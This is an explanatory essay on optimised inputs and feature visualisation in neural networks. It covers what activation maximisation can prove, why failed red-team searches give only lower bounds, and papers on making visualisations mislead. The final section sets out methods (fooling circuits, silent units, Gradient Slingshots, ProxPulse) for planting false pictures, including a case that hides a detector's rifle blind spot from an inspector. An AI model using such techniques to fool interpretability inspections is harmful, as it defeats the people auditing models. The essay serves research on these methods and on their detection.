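# Optimised inputs as existence proofs rather than evidence of typical behaviour

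## What an optimised input can and cannot establish

An optimised input is an image, prompt or other input to a neural network that someone found by searching for one that produces a chosen result. The result may be a strong response in one small part of the network or a particular answer from the whole network. Researchers use these inputs to work out what the parts of a network do and to check whether a model can produce outputs that its developers have tried to prevent. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the practice to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. Later work with the same technique found cells that fire for faces, and for one particular actress.

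An optimised input proves that a network can produce a particular result. It is weak evidence, or none at all, of how often the network produces that result or what it does with the inputs it ordinarily receives. People can easily mistake a possible result for a typical one, because the optimised input is usually more striking than the network's ordinary behaviour.

### Networks, units and searches

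A trained neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed series of calculations. In an image classifier, the input numbers are the colours of the pixels, and the output numbers are scores for categories such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Layers of small components called units carry out the calculations. A unit can be, for example, a single neuron or a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image). A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given network input. We write this activation as $f(x)$, where $x$ is the network's input and $f$ is the whole calculation that leads from the input to the activation.

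The notation also applies to whole models. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. BERT, a language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A model that writes text computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. In greedy decoding, it always adds the most probable token. The same prompt then always leads to the same text, so $f(x)$ can be 1 if prompt $x$ leads to a certain sentence and 0 otherwise, and one run is enough to determine which. If the model instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, one prompt can lead to many texts, and $f(x)$ has to be the probability that $x$ leads to the sentence.

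A search needs an objective, which is the number it tries to push up. In activation maximisation the objective is the activation of one unit, and the aim is the input at which that activation is largest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

The usual method for images follows the gradient, the list of slopes that give, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value grew slightly. Starting from a random image, the program shifts every pixel a little in the direction that helps, recomputes the slopes and repeats:

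$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial x_k}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step, and the network stays fixed. The program stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps. Text cannot be changed in such small steps because tokens are discrete, so searches over prompts work at least partly by trial and error. The program swaps a token and keeps the swap if the objective rises. The search budget is the number of steps, candidates and restarts that the researcher allows.

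Neither method is guaranteed to find the true maximum. The function has many peaks, and a search that climbs one of them can miss a higher one. In practice, $x^*$ is the best input the search found.

### Five claims

Let $X$ be the set of inputs that the search may use, and $t$ some level of response that matters. People use $x^*$ to support claims of five kinds:

1. Existence. Some allowed input gives a response of at least $t$: $\exists x \in X : f(x) \geq t$.
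2. A lower bound on the maximum. The largest possible response is at least the one found: $\max_{x \in X} f(x) \geq f(x^*)$.
3. Refutation. Somebody has asserted that the model never does this, $\forall x \in X : f(x) < t$, and the assertion is false.
4. Frequency. When inputs come from a distribution $D$, a share $p$ of them gives the response: $P_{x \sim D}[f(x) \geq t] = p$. An input distribution is a population of inputs together with their probabilities.
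5. Selectivity. Property $A$ of the input causes the response, and the things that merely accompany $A$ do not. For pairs of inputs that differ only in $A$, the difference in $f$ is large; for pairs that agree on $A$ and differ elsewhere, it is small.

One run of the network on $x^*$ is enough to establish existence, the lower bound and the refutation. It does not matter how strange $x^*$ looks, how much computing it took to find, or whether anybody would ever type it. It only has to belong to the set $X$ that the claim covers, and people do dispute whether it does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size, under a certain measure of size. An attack that succeeds with another kind of change is useful research, they write, but it does not break the defence, because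 the claim did not cover such changes.

A study of BERT gives an idea of how much can depend on $X$. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised inputs for 924 neurons, and let the search range over arbitrary mixtures of words as well as real ones. The inputs it found gave an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron gave 1.28 on average, about 3 per cent as much. Nor were the optimised mixtures near to any word: their average similarity to the closest one was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. So the maximum is at least 42 or so if mixtures count as inputs, and far lower if only single words do. The researchers take the gap as a sign that explaining a neuron by its favourite word misses most of what the neuron encodes. One could as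 well read it the other way round, since BERT in ordinary use only ever receives real tokens, and much of that range may never come into play. (Whole sentences, which this experiment did not try, might land somewhere between.)

Finding $x^*$ does not establish how often inputs from $D$ give a high value of $f$. The search selected $x^*$ because $f(x^*)$ is high, and it could have returned the same input whether such inputs make up half of $D$ or one part in a trillion. At most, $x^*$ shows that $p$ is above zero, and only if $D$ can produce $x^*$ or something very close to it.

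The position is less clear for selectivity. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill that did much to popularise the method, argues that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from those that merely occur alongside the causes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit activated by a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A search that adds only what raises the activation should leave out the branch if the branch has no effect.

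That is a real advantage, but the finished image still has many properties at once, and a selectivity claim is about pairs of inputs, not single images. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Further searches, with an added term that forced the results to differ from one another, gave images without eyes. Photographs then supported a broader reading, that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur, and one photograph that activated it showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, sometimes above the hartebeest score, because the two antelopes look alike. So $x^*$ suggests a hypothesis about selectivity, which has to be tested with other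 inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends using such images to explore and not to confirm.

### A million images and one more

Suppose a researcher runs a million natural images, meaning images from real data rather than ones made by optimisation, through a network. She records the activation of one unit, which is never negative. The activation stays below 1 on 99 per cent of the images and never exceeds 8. She then uses activation maximisation to produce an image on which the unit's activation is 20.

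The unit's maximum is therefore at least 20, which rules out 8 as its ceiling. This does not establish an upper limit, because a longer search might reach 25, or 2,000.

Finding the optimised image does not change the unit's typical activation. The average over the million natural images cannot exceed $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 8 = 1.07$, and adding the optimised image to the collection would raise it by less than 0.00002. Another unit could also give 20 on its own optimised image but exceed 15 on 99 per cent of the natural ones. Only the natural images would reveal that the two units behave quite differently. If the million images are a random draw from some larger population, the researcher can also conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three in a million images in that population activate the first unit above 8, an estimate that does not depend on the optimised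 image.

It is harder to establish what the unit detects. Suppose the optimised image shows dark rings on a pale ground and looks to most people like a crowd of eyes. The unit could detect eyes, but it could also detect rings, tight curves or dark shapes on light. To choose among these guesses, the researcher would have to change one property of the image at a time and look through the 10,000 or so natural images that produce an activation of 1 or more. If those images show bicycle wheels and dinner plates, the guess about eyes was wrong. If they have nothing to do with rings, the optimised image reveals a real property of the function the unit computes, but one that plays no part in its response to natural images.

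Geirhos and colleagues report that images made by activation maximisation usually activate units far more strongly than natural images do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a network that predicts human brain activity. An optimised stimulus activated the network's version of a face-selective area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns against concluding that the network treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison rests on one photograph and one line drawing, so the factor of four is only a rough figure.

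### Why a failed search proves so little

The claim that no such input exists covers every member of $X$, but a search tests only a few of them. Philosophers of science know this point from Karl Popper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none in another. In computing, the best-known version is Dijkstra's statement in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, but trying all $2^{54}$ of them would have taken more than 10,000 years.

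If an exhaustive search fails to find an input with some property, no such input exists. Baeumel and colleagues tried every item in BERT's vocabulary on each neuron, so their figure for the best single word is an exact maximum. A mathematical proof that covers all of $X$ is equally conclusive. But trying every greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels is infeasible, because the number of possible images has more than 150,000 digits.

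Without such a guarantee, a failed search may reflect only the limits of the method. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that distort a network's gradients, so that a search following them stalls even though the inputs that fool the network still exist. Random trials do no better when the fault is rare, since a million of them have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure that happens one time in a billion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a case from computer security. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a class of memory bugs. When another team gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) remarks that tests are now widely understood to give only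 a lower bound on a model's capability, so the strength of a claim that a model cannot do something depends on how hard the testers tried to get it to do so.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack can find weaknesses that exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing this by altering a defence so that it certainly has a weakness, then running the original attack on the altered version. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure against the real defence is no evidence that the defence is robust. Passing the test does not make a failure proof of robustness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the same idea. If a procedure succeeds against 90 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of sound ones, its failure divides the odds that the model is faulty by nine. If it succeeds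 against 90 per cent of both, its failure leaves the odds unchanged.

### "Typical" requires a distribution

A run of failures to elicit a behaviour can be good evidence that the behaviour is rare, provided that the inputs are a random sample. Kaur calculates that 520 independent prompts with no harmful answer put the rate of harmful answers below 0.57 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But that bound applies only to the distribution from which the test prompts were drawn, $Q$. It places no limit on the rate under the distribution in actual use, $P$, without a further assumption that links the two. The harmful answers could all come from prompts that are very rare under $Q$ but make up nearly all of $P$.

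The "typical" behaviour of a unit also depends on the population of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at top dataset examples, the natural inputs that activate a unit more strongly than nearly all others in a dataset. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top examples among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences that opened with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons that the team examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Researchers who use natural inputs instead of optimised ones therefore still need to name the population.

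A search can also define a distribution, made up of the inputs it tends to return. If 90 of 100 runs of an attack on a model succeed, 90 per cent is a real frequency, but only for that attack, on that budget, against that model. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate also depends on the procedure that elicits the harm and the rule for scoring it, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

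## Images synthesised to activate units in vision networks

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation as a way to see past a network's first layer. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so its weights, printed as an image, already show what it responds to. Units in higher layers have no such list of weights, and the researchers proposed to search for an image instead:

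$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} f(x)$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and the search fixes it at $\rho$. Without that limit a first-layer unit would have no maximum, because doubling every pixel doubles the weighted sum. With it, the solution for a unit with weights $w$ is $x^* = \rho w / \|w\|$, which is the weights rescaled to norm $\rho$. This image describes the unit almost completely, since anyone who has it can work out which of two other images the unit responds to more. Inputs reach higher units through several nonlinear steps, so their optimised images no longer allow this comparison.

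The program followed the gradient from a random image and rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of the dataset's images. It stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. The networks were small and had been trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. From nine random starts, the search mostly reached roughly the same pattern for a given unit, and that pattern mostly produced little activation in the other units. The researchers had not expected this, since the mathematics does not guarantee a single peak. They suggested that a pattern of maximal response "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

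On larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one optimum, and Erhan and colleagues doubted that higher units would have simple pictures as images grew. They had also let pixel values go outside the range of the training data, because keeping the digit images within it gave worse pictures. An optimised input could therefore be an image that no scanner would produce.

### Fooling images

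Later networks classified photographs a few hundred pixels wide, and on these the plain search produces something close to static. *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, calls the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". They do not fully understand why it happens. Part of the cause seems to be that layers which shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search follows. A simpler reason is that very few arrangements of pixels look like an object, and the objective does not reward looking like one.

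*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes searches for images that a network assigns to a given class with high confidence. Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm instead of the gradient. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, altered one at random, and replaced the best image in any class where the altered version scored higher. On a network that reads handwritten digits, every run reached scores of 99.99 per cent for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. Retraining the network to recognise such images as a separate class did not help much, because the search still found new ones after many rounds.

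The researchers then used AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to test two ways of representing an image. When each pixel could mutate independently, the images looked like static and the median score after 20,000 generations was only 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes still had an image that scored 99 per cent or more. In the other version, a small function computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to the score for real photographs, and the images had stripes, grids and repeated motifs. An image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, but no ball. Neither version used penalties, and they differed only in which images a mutation could easily reach, which was enough to change both how the images looked and how often the search succeeded.

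These images prove that the networks can give near-certain scores to patterns no person would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues went further and suggested that such networks tend to learn the parts and textures of objects but not their global structure. They changed their minds two years later, for reasons given below.

### What each constraint does

Anyone who wants to know what a unit does with photographs needs legible images, and most of the well-known papers up to 2017 contributed a new way of getting them. The usual method adds a regularisation term $R(x)$, a number that is large for images the researcher considers unnatural:

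$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ f(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \epsilon \left( \frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial x_k} - \lambda \frac{\partial R(x_k)}{\partial x_k} \right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for a more acceptable image. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues connect this to probability. Suppose $f(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability $p(y|x)$ that a classifier assigns to class $y$, $R(x)$ is $-\log p(x)$ for some assumed distribution of images, and $\lambda$ is 1. The search then maximises

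$$\log p(y|x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x, y)$$

and so returns the most probable image of that class under the assumption. Leaving out $R$ amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely. Penalising squared pixel values amounts to assuming a bell curve around a blank image. Either way the researcher has made a guess about which images are likely, and the picture depends on the guess.

Smoothness penalties target the noise directly. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in static and small in a clear sky. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers because earlier images were hard to recognise. One blurred the image slightly during the search. These methods suppress all kinds of fine detail, including real edges, though total variation preserves edges better than blurring does.

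With random transformations, the program applies a small random shift, rotation or rescaling $\tau$ to the image before each step, so it increases the average $\mathbb{E}_\tau[f(\tau(x))]$ rather than $f(x)$. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when it moves by a pixel or two, so the search does not retain it. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5 per cent.

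The same article also changed the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and the program adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that coarse and fine ones carried equal energy. This doesn't move the peaks of $f$, but it changes which peak the search climbs. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also constrain it. The activation was still rising as they added exponentially more steps, so their images depend partly on when they stopped.

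A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) goes too far in presenting this as ensuring that the images "lie in the space of natural images", because many images that look nothing like photographs have the same balance of coarse and fine waves.

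Learned generators constrain the image much more. A second network $G$ learns to turn a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the search looks for the code that maximises $f(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)$. The results look far more like photographs, but an eye or a patch of sky in them may come from the generator and not from the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the generator, which had learned from ordinary photographs, produced images with swapped colours. This suggests that the colours came from the classifier, but we can't assume the same of every object and background.

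### The same unit with a different reference set

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, give up maximisation altogether. Their program takes about 50 reference images, which for a class are random photographs of that class and for a hidden unit are the crops that activate it most. It runs them through the network and records the activations in several layers. For each channel it sorts the $n$ activations that the synthesised image produces at different positions, does the same for each reference image, averages the sorted reference lists, and adjusts the synthesised image to reduce

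$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( z_{(i)} - \bar{z}^{\,\mathrm{ref}}_{(i)} \right)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation. A picture with thirty ladybirds produces too many high values to match photographs with one, so the method discourages repetition. For hidden units the program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit, because grass that merely accompanies a bird's beak would otherwise find its way into the picture.

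VITAL's images are easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the intended class for 66.6 per cent of the images VITAL made for the classes of one network, ResNet50, compared with 12.9 per cent of MACO's images and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. ResNet50 itself assigned only 29.4 per cent of the MACO images to the class they were optimised for. One MACO image for "Maltese dog" scored highest as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" next. The comparison may put MACO at a disadvantage, because its search scored small, enlarged crops rather than the whole image. That would also help to explain the repetition, since every crop has to activate the unit.

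Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images for 90 hidden units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, the MACO images and those from a plain wave-based search activated the units less than the photographs did. Other researchers usually find the opposite, and the settings may account for the difference. Still, the result means that an image from a constrained search can activate a unit far less than the maximum possible, and may not even raise the lower bound set by photographs.

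An experiment with contaminated references shows most directly how much the constraint contributes. The researchers added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set without changing the network. CLIP's success rate fell from 66.6 to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent, while ResNet50 still assigned more than 99.8 per cent of the images to the intended class. The network gives the right label to a great many images, and the reference set determines which of them the reader sees. The optional weighting also affects the images. It reduced the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, to the cap and the spore print, and removing the weighting brought back the rest of the mushroom.

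### One unit, several pictures

The starting image, like the constraints, helps determine which strongly activating image the optimisation produces. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. For each class, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters according to the network's internal activations. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from that blurry average.

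The searches then produced several dissimilar pictures for a single unit. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the shop front seen from the car park. For "movie theater", they showed rows of seats inside, and the façade by day and by night. When the researchers started from a blend of two ostrich photographs, one a close-up and the other a distant view, the search usually settled on one type rather than a mixture. So a single unit can respond strongly to images that have little in common, and a researcher who runs one search sees only one of them. The researchers set the number of clusters to ten by hand, however, so ten is not a count of the types of image a unit responds to.

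The absence of something from the synthesised images does not show that the unit ignores it. Searches that began from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers ended with whole ones. The network may never have connected stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common that the search moves towards them from almost any starting image.

The opposite happened in the hidden layers just before the output. One unit responded to photographs of turtles and scuba divers, but also to photographs of sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The search produced something like a turtle in goggles whichever cluster it started from. This weakens the inference that Erhan and colleagues drew from their nine starts. Agreement among searches is evidence about where the peaks of $f$ lie and how easily a search reaches them, but the photographs that activate the unit can still vary widely.

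Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew their earlier reading of the fooling images because of the 2016 pictures. They concluded that networks do learn global structure, since the pictures showed whole objects in plausible settings. But the search began from an average of real photographs, which already supplied a rough layout. The objects it produced often differed in size from the outlines in that average, which suggests that some of the structure came from the network, though it is hard to say how much. Whichever reading is right, the fooling images still prove that unrecognisable images can get near-certain scores.

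### Causes and correlates

The unit for dogs' fur shows why Olah and his co-authors expect optimisation to separate causes from correlates. Fur and eyes nearly always appear together in photographs of dogs' faces, so looking at the photographs would not show which one activates the unit. The optimised images without eyes are an existence proof that the unit does not need eyes to activate.

The method works less well in the other direction, because a feature that appears in the image may not contribute to the activation. *Feature Visualization* warns that forcing several images to differ can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear. The article also ranks the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, with a closer connection to real use, but reintroduce the misleading correlations that weak constraints avoid. The argument about causes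 is therefore strongest for the images that are hardest to read. Even in those images, the static that activates the unit is not what activates it on a photograph.

Researchers get the best results when they treat an optimised image as a hint about a network's ordinary behaviour, then test that hint on altered natural inputs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly, and the new caption still mentioned a bird. In another case, videos optimised for an activity-recognition network looked like unrelated frames. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top labels hardly changed.

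### What published accounts claim

Many descriptions of the method infer the unit's function directly from the image. Olah and others wrote in a 2018 follow-up that "Feature visualization helps us answer what the network detects", which Geirhos and colleagues quote in a collection of such statements. Recent papers use similar language. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to sparse autoencoder latents, which are directions in a network's internal activations, learned by an auxiliary network, that each tend to track one pattern. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to groups of neurons behind a classifier's prediction. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) extend it to vision transformers, a newer type of network, and repeat the argument about causes almost word for word.

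| Source | What the image is said to show | What the search looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | Possibly a first approximation to what the unit does | The most activating pattern of fixed norm from nine random starts |
| *SALVE* | The pattern a latent has learned to detect | An image with a high activation, less penalties for large pixel values and roughness, under random transformations |
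| *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* | The features that the neurons encode | Wave phases that give a high summed activation, with the wave strengths fixed |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | The causes of a response, without the correlates | Wave coefficients that give a high activation, after 1,000 steps under random transformations |

None of these searches measures the unit's response to a photograph. Moving from the right-hand column to the middle one requires assuming that whatever activates the unit most strongly under the chosen constraint also activates it in ordinary use. Leavitt and Morcos, whom Geirhos and colleagues list among the critics, warned in 2020 against assuming that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour. The assumption may hold for many units. Researchers have since tested it by asking people to predict activations from the pictures, and by building networks in which it fails.

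Zhu and Cangelosi's own results show how easily inferring a network's typical behaviour from optimised images can go wrong. Their images for MobileNet, a small classifier, contain many ladybirds or butterflies where a photograph would have one, which they take as a sign that the network relies heavily on local features. The fooling images once suggested much the same conclusion. But a search that can add another ladybird wherever that raises the score will often do so, and in their survey Nguyen and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation for such repetition. Testing the two explanations would require showing MobileNet photographs with one ladybird and with several, or with a ladybird's parts rearranged, and comparing the activations.

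## Networks built so that the synthesised image misleads

Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which a unit's optimised image is unrelated to the photographs that activate it. They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant natural images. They constructed such units in two ways. Other researchers later got a similar result by training alone.

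### The fooling circuit

The first construction adds units to Inception-V1, a classifier whose last layer has one unit for each of 1,000 classes. In the researchers' example, one of these units responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The aim is a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but yields a picture of a doughnut under activation maximisation. The circuit has six units:

- $F$ is the existing feather unit.
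- $D$ is the existing doughnut unit.
- $E$ is a small classifier that takes the input image and outputs 1 if the image is natural and 0 if it comes from a search.
- $B$ outputs $\max(0, D - kE)$, where $k$ is a constant at least as large as any activation of $D$ or $F$. It passes on the doughnut activation for synthetic images and gives zero for natural ones.
- $C$ outputs $\max(0, F + kE - k)$. It passes on the feather activation for natural images and gives zero for synthetic ones.
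- $A$ outputs $B + C$. This is the unit that someone inspecting the network would visualise.

Suppose $D$ gives 3 and $F$ gives 7 on some image, and $k$ is 100. If the image is a photograph, $B$ is $\max(0, 3 - 100) = 0$ and $C$ is $\max(0, 7 + 100 - 100) = 7$, so $A$ gives 7, the feather activation. If the image is synthetic, $B$ is 3 and $C$ is $\max(0, 7 - 100) = 0$, so $A$ gives 3, the doughnut activation.

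Activation maximisation starts from random noise, where $E$ is 0 and $A$ therefore equals $D$, so the program follows the slopes of the doughnut unit. The image turns into a synthetic doughnut but never looks enough like a photograph for $E$ to switch to 1, so $F$ has no influence on the result. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a network can always combine two units in this way if their activations are bounded and no image can occur both in the natural data and in the search.

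Only the classifier $E$ needs training. The researchers trained it on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images taken from early, middle and late stages of many searches. On new images it was right 99.49 per cent of the time. It mistook about one photograph in 300 for a synthetic image, which is why the circuit slightly lowers the network's accuracy. With a copy of the circuit on every unit in the last layer, Inception-V1's top-1 accuracy (the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring class is correct) fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. The image synthesised for each unit was now the one that belonged to the unit 100 places away.

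The picture can come from outside the network. The researchers also replaced $D$ with a unit whose weights were the pixel values of the *Mona Lisa*. The optimised image for such a unit is a rescaled copy of its weights, so the search returned a somewhat distorted *Mona Lisa*.

### Silent units

The second construction needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that a search usually drives a unit's activation far above anything that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues took a layer of 512 units in ResNet-50, another image classifier, and added a second term to each unit's output $y$:

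$$\bar{y} = y + \Delta y, \qquad \Delta y = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{Conv}(x, \bar{\Theta}) + b\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, and $\mathrm{Conv}(x, \bar{\Theta})$ applies a filter with weights $\bar{\Theta}$ at every position. The filter is a mixture, $\bar{\Theta} = \alpha\Theta + \beta\,\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$, of the original unit's filter $\Theta$ and a strong pattern $\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$ at right angles to it. The researchers set the negative number $b$ from the largest response that natural images produced, so that $\Delta y$ is zero on all of them, and they therefore call the added unit silent.

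During a search, the image activates the original unit more and more strongly. Because the added filter contains part of the original one, its response also rises until it exceeds the threshold. From then on, $\Delta y$ dominates and the search follows the planted pattern. The search produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, while the network's accuracy did not change. On 5,878 photographs of objects outside the classes it had learned, the altered network always made the same prediction as the original. The fooling circuit changed 81 of those predictions.

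The method works less well when the gap between synthetic and natural activations is smaller. Geirhos and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small, deliberate changes in its input. The two ranges were closer together in that network, and for some units a few photographs gave slightly higher activations than the synthesised images did. A threshold above every photograph's activation would have left some units with their original synthesised images, so the researchers set it using the 99th percentile of natural activations. As a result, the added units responded to some photographs, and accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent. If the gap closed altogether, nobody could plant a picture in this way without also changing the unit's response to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concede that a search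 that stopped at a moderate activation might avoid the planted pattern, though a developer who knew about that search could adapt to it.

### Gradient Slingshots

Both constructions add parts that a standard network does not have. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that anyone able to run activation maximisation has access to the whole network and could notice the additions. Their own method trains the network further, which changes its weights but not its architecture.

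It exploits the predictable start of the search. Standard software begins from faint random noise around a known average, so the attacker knows roughly which images a search will pass through on its way to a chosen target $x^t$. The researchers call this region a tunnel. They sample points from it and train the network so that, at each of them, the slopes of the unit's activation point to the target:

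$$\nabla f(x) = \gamma\,(x^t - x)$$

A step of size $\epsilon$ then moves the image from $x_k$ to $x_k + \epsilon\gamma(x^t - x_k)$, which multiplies its distance from the target $x^t$ by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, about half a per cent of the distance remains after 50 steps. The proof that the search converges to the target covers plain gradient steps without random transformations, but the method also worked with them in experiments.

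Integrating the slopes gives the shape of the function inside the tunnel:

$$f(x) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|x^t - x\|^2$$

This is a smooth hill that peaks at the target. The constant $C$ sets its height and can take any value, so the unit may respond far more strongly to other images. The search stops at the target because every slope in the tunnel leads there. A second part of the training objective keeps the layer's activations on ordinary images close to their original values, and a weight balances the two aims.

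The loss of accuracy from making a synthesised image misleading depends on the network. Bareeva and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 so that the image synthesised for its "wolf spider" unit showed features of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball, and accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent. The unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The new image had the dog's eyes, its spots and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the target photograph. Among sixteen smaller networks trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the four narrowest, with the fewest channels per layer, lost between 30 and 51 percentage points, and the four widest lost between 2 and 5. A network seems to need spare capacity to store a false image without losing much accuracy. Large modern networks are more likely to have that capacity.

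Somebody might do this to hide a fault from an inspector, as one case study shows. The researchers trained a weapon detector on data that labelled every assault rifle as harmless, so it let all of them through. One direction in the network's internal activations tracked assault rifles, and the image optimised for that direction showed one, which could have alerted an inspector to the fault. After about five minutes of further training on a single processor, the optimised image showed a penguin. The detector still let every assault rifle through, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.30 to 98.04 per cent.

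### Comparing the picture with photographs

Because the training objective preserves activations on ordinary images, Bareeva and colleagues propose detecting the manipulation by looking at the dataset images that produce the highest activations. For the rifle direction, about 91 of the 100 most activating test images were the same before and after the attack, and there were no penguins among them. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same. The top 100 contained only one Dalmatian, but it ranked first, so someone who looked only at the top image would have thought it confirmed the misleading synthesised image. The check therefore requires looking at many of the top images, drawn from a suitable test set.

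Checking a synthesised image against the photographs that most activate a unit also fails if the attacker changes which photographs those are. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes training that does this while holding the network's outputs nearly constant. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed the synthesised images and the top photographs together. Their method, ProxPulse, raises the activations of all channels in a layer on images close to a few chosen targets. In AlexNet, it made most channels in a layer share the same synthesised image and the same top photographs, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

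It is less certain whether ProxPulse misrepresents the channels or changes what they do. In one layer of AlexNet, a channel still ranked the training images in a fairly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order). In the layer before it, the correlation was −0.28, and Nanfack and colleagues accept that the channels' behaviour had probably changed. The new pictures of those channels may therefore be partly accurate. Bareeva and colleagues had much less success with ProxPulse on an output unit of ResNet-50, where accuracy fell to 69 per cent or lower and the picture's content came no closer to the target.

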